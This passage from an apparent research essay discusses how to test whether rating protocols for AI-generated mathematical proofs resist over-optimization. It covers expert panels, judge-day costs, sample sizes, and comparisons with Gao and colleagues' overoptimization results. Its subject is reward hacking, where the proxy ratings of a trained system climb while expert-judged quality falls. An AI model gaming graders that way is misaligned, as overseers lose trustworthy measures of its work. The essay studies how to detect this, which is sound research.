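The panel could share the raters' biases, in which case the first row would be misleading. Planted errors and some theorems with formal proofs would give a partial check on correctness. There is no comparable check for significance, and testing delayed judgment would take years.

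The other four protections are feasible for competition problems. Suppose each of five runs has enough expert time for 3,000 ordinary ratings, and the panel and the protocol's raters both read 50 proofs from each run at each of four stages. At the Open Proof Corpus's rate, with double time for the panel, the work would take about 920 judge-days, or 14 weeks for 13 judges. At First Proof's rate, it would take one person 120 years. Fifty proofs per stage would be enough to reliably detect only differences of at least about 20 percentage points, roughly the size of the effects that Wen and colleagues reported in 2024.

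The clearest sign that a protocol had failed would be a gap between its ratings and the panel's that widened as fast as it does with ordinary ratings. A protocol would also fail if the panel's ratings peaked no higher than they did with ordinary ratings, even if they then declined more slowly. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that penalising their system for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, which requires no expert time. The experimenters should therefore compare the best result that each protocol reaches, as well as the results after equal amounts of training.

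Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind with mathematicians. Experts assessed DeepSeekMath-V2's final proofs, but the team did not compare ways of collecting the original scores. In the QED-Nano project, one evaluator checked an AI grader's marks against a sample of proofs and found a large discrepancy on only one problem. That check also did not compare the training method with an alternative.

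Other experiments with human graders applied only light optimization pressure. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the best of 16 proofs scored 4.62 out of 7 when experts chose it and 4.14 when the AI grader did. For the Open Proof Corpus, the share of correct proofs rose from 26% to 47% when an AI judge ranked several candidates and picked the best. Both results show that modest selection can improve proofs. But choosing the best of 16 corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 1.8, whereas Gao and colleagues went up to about 10.
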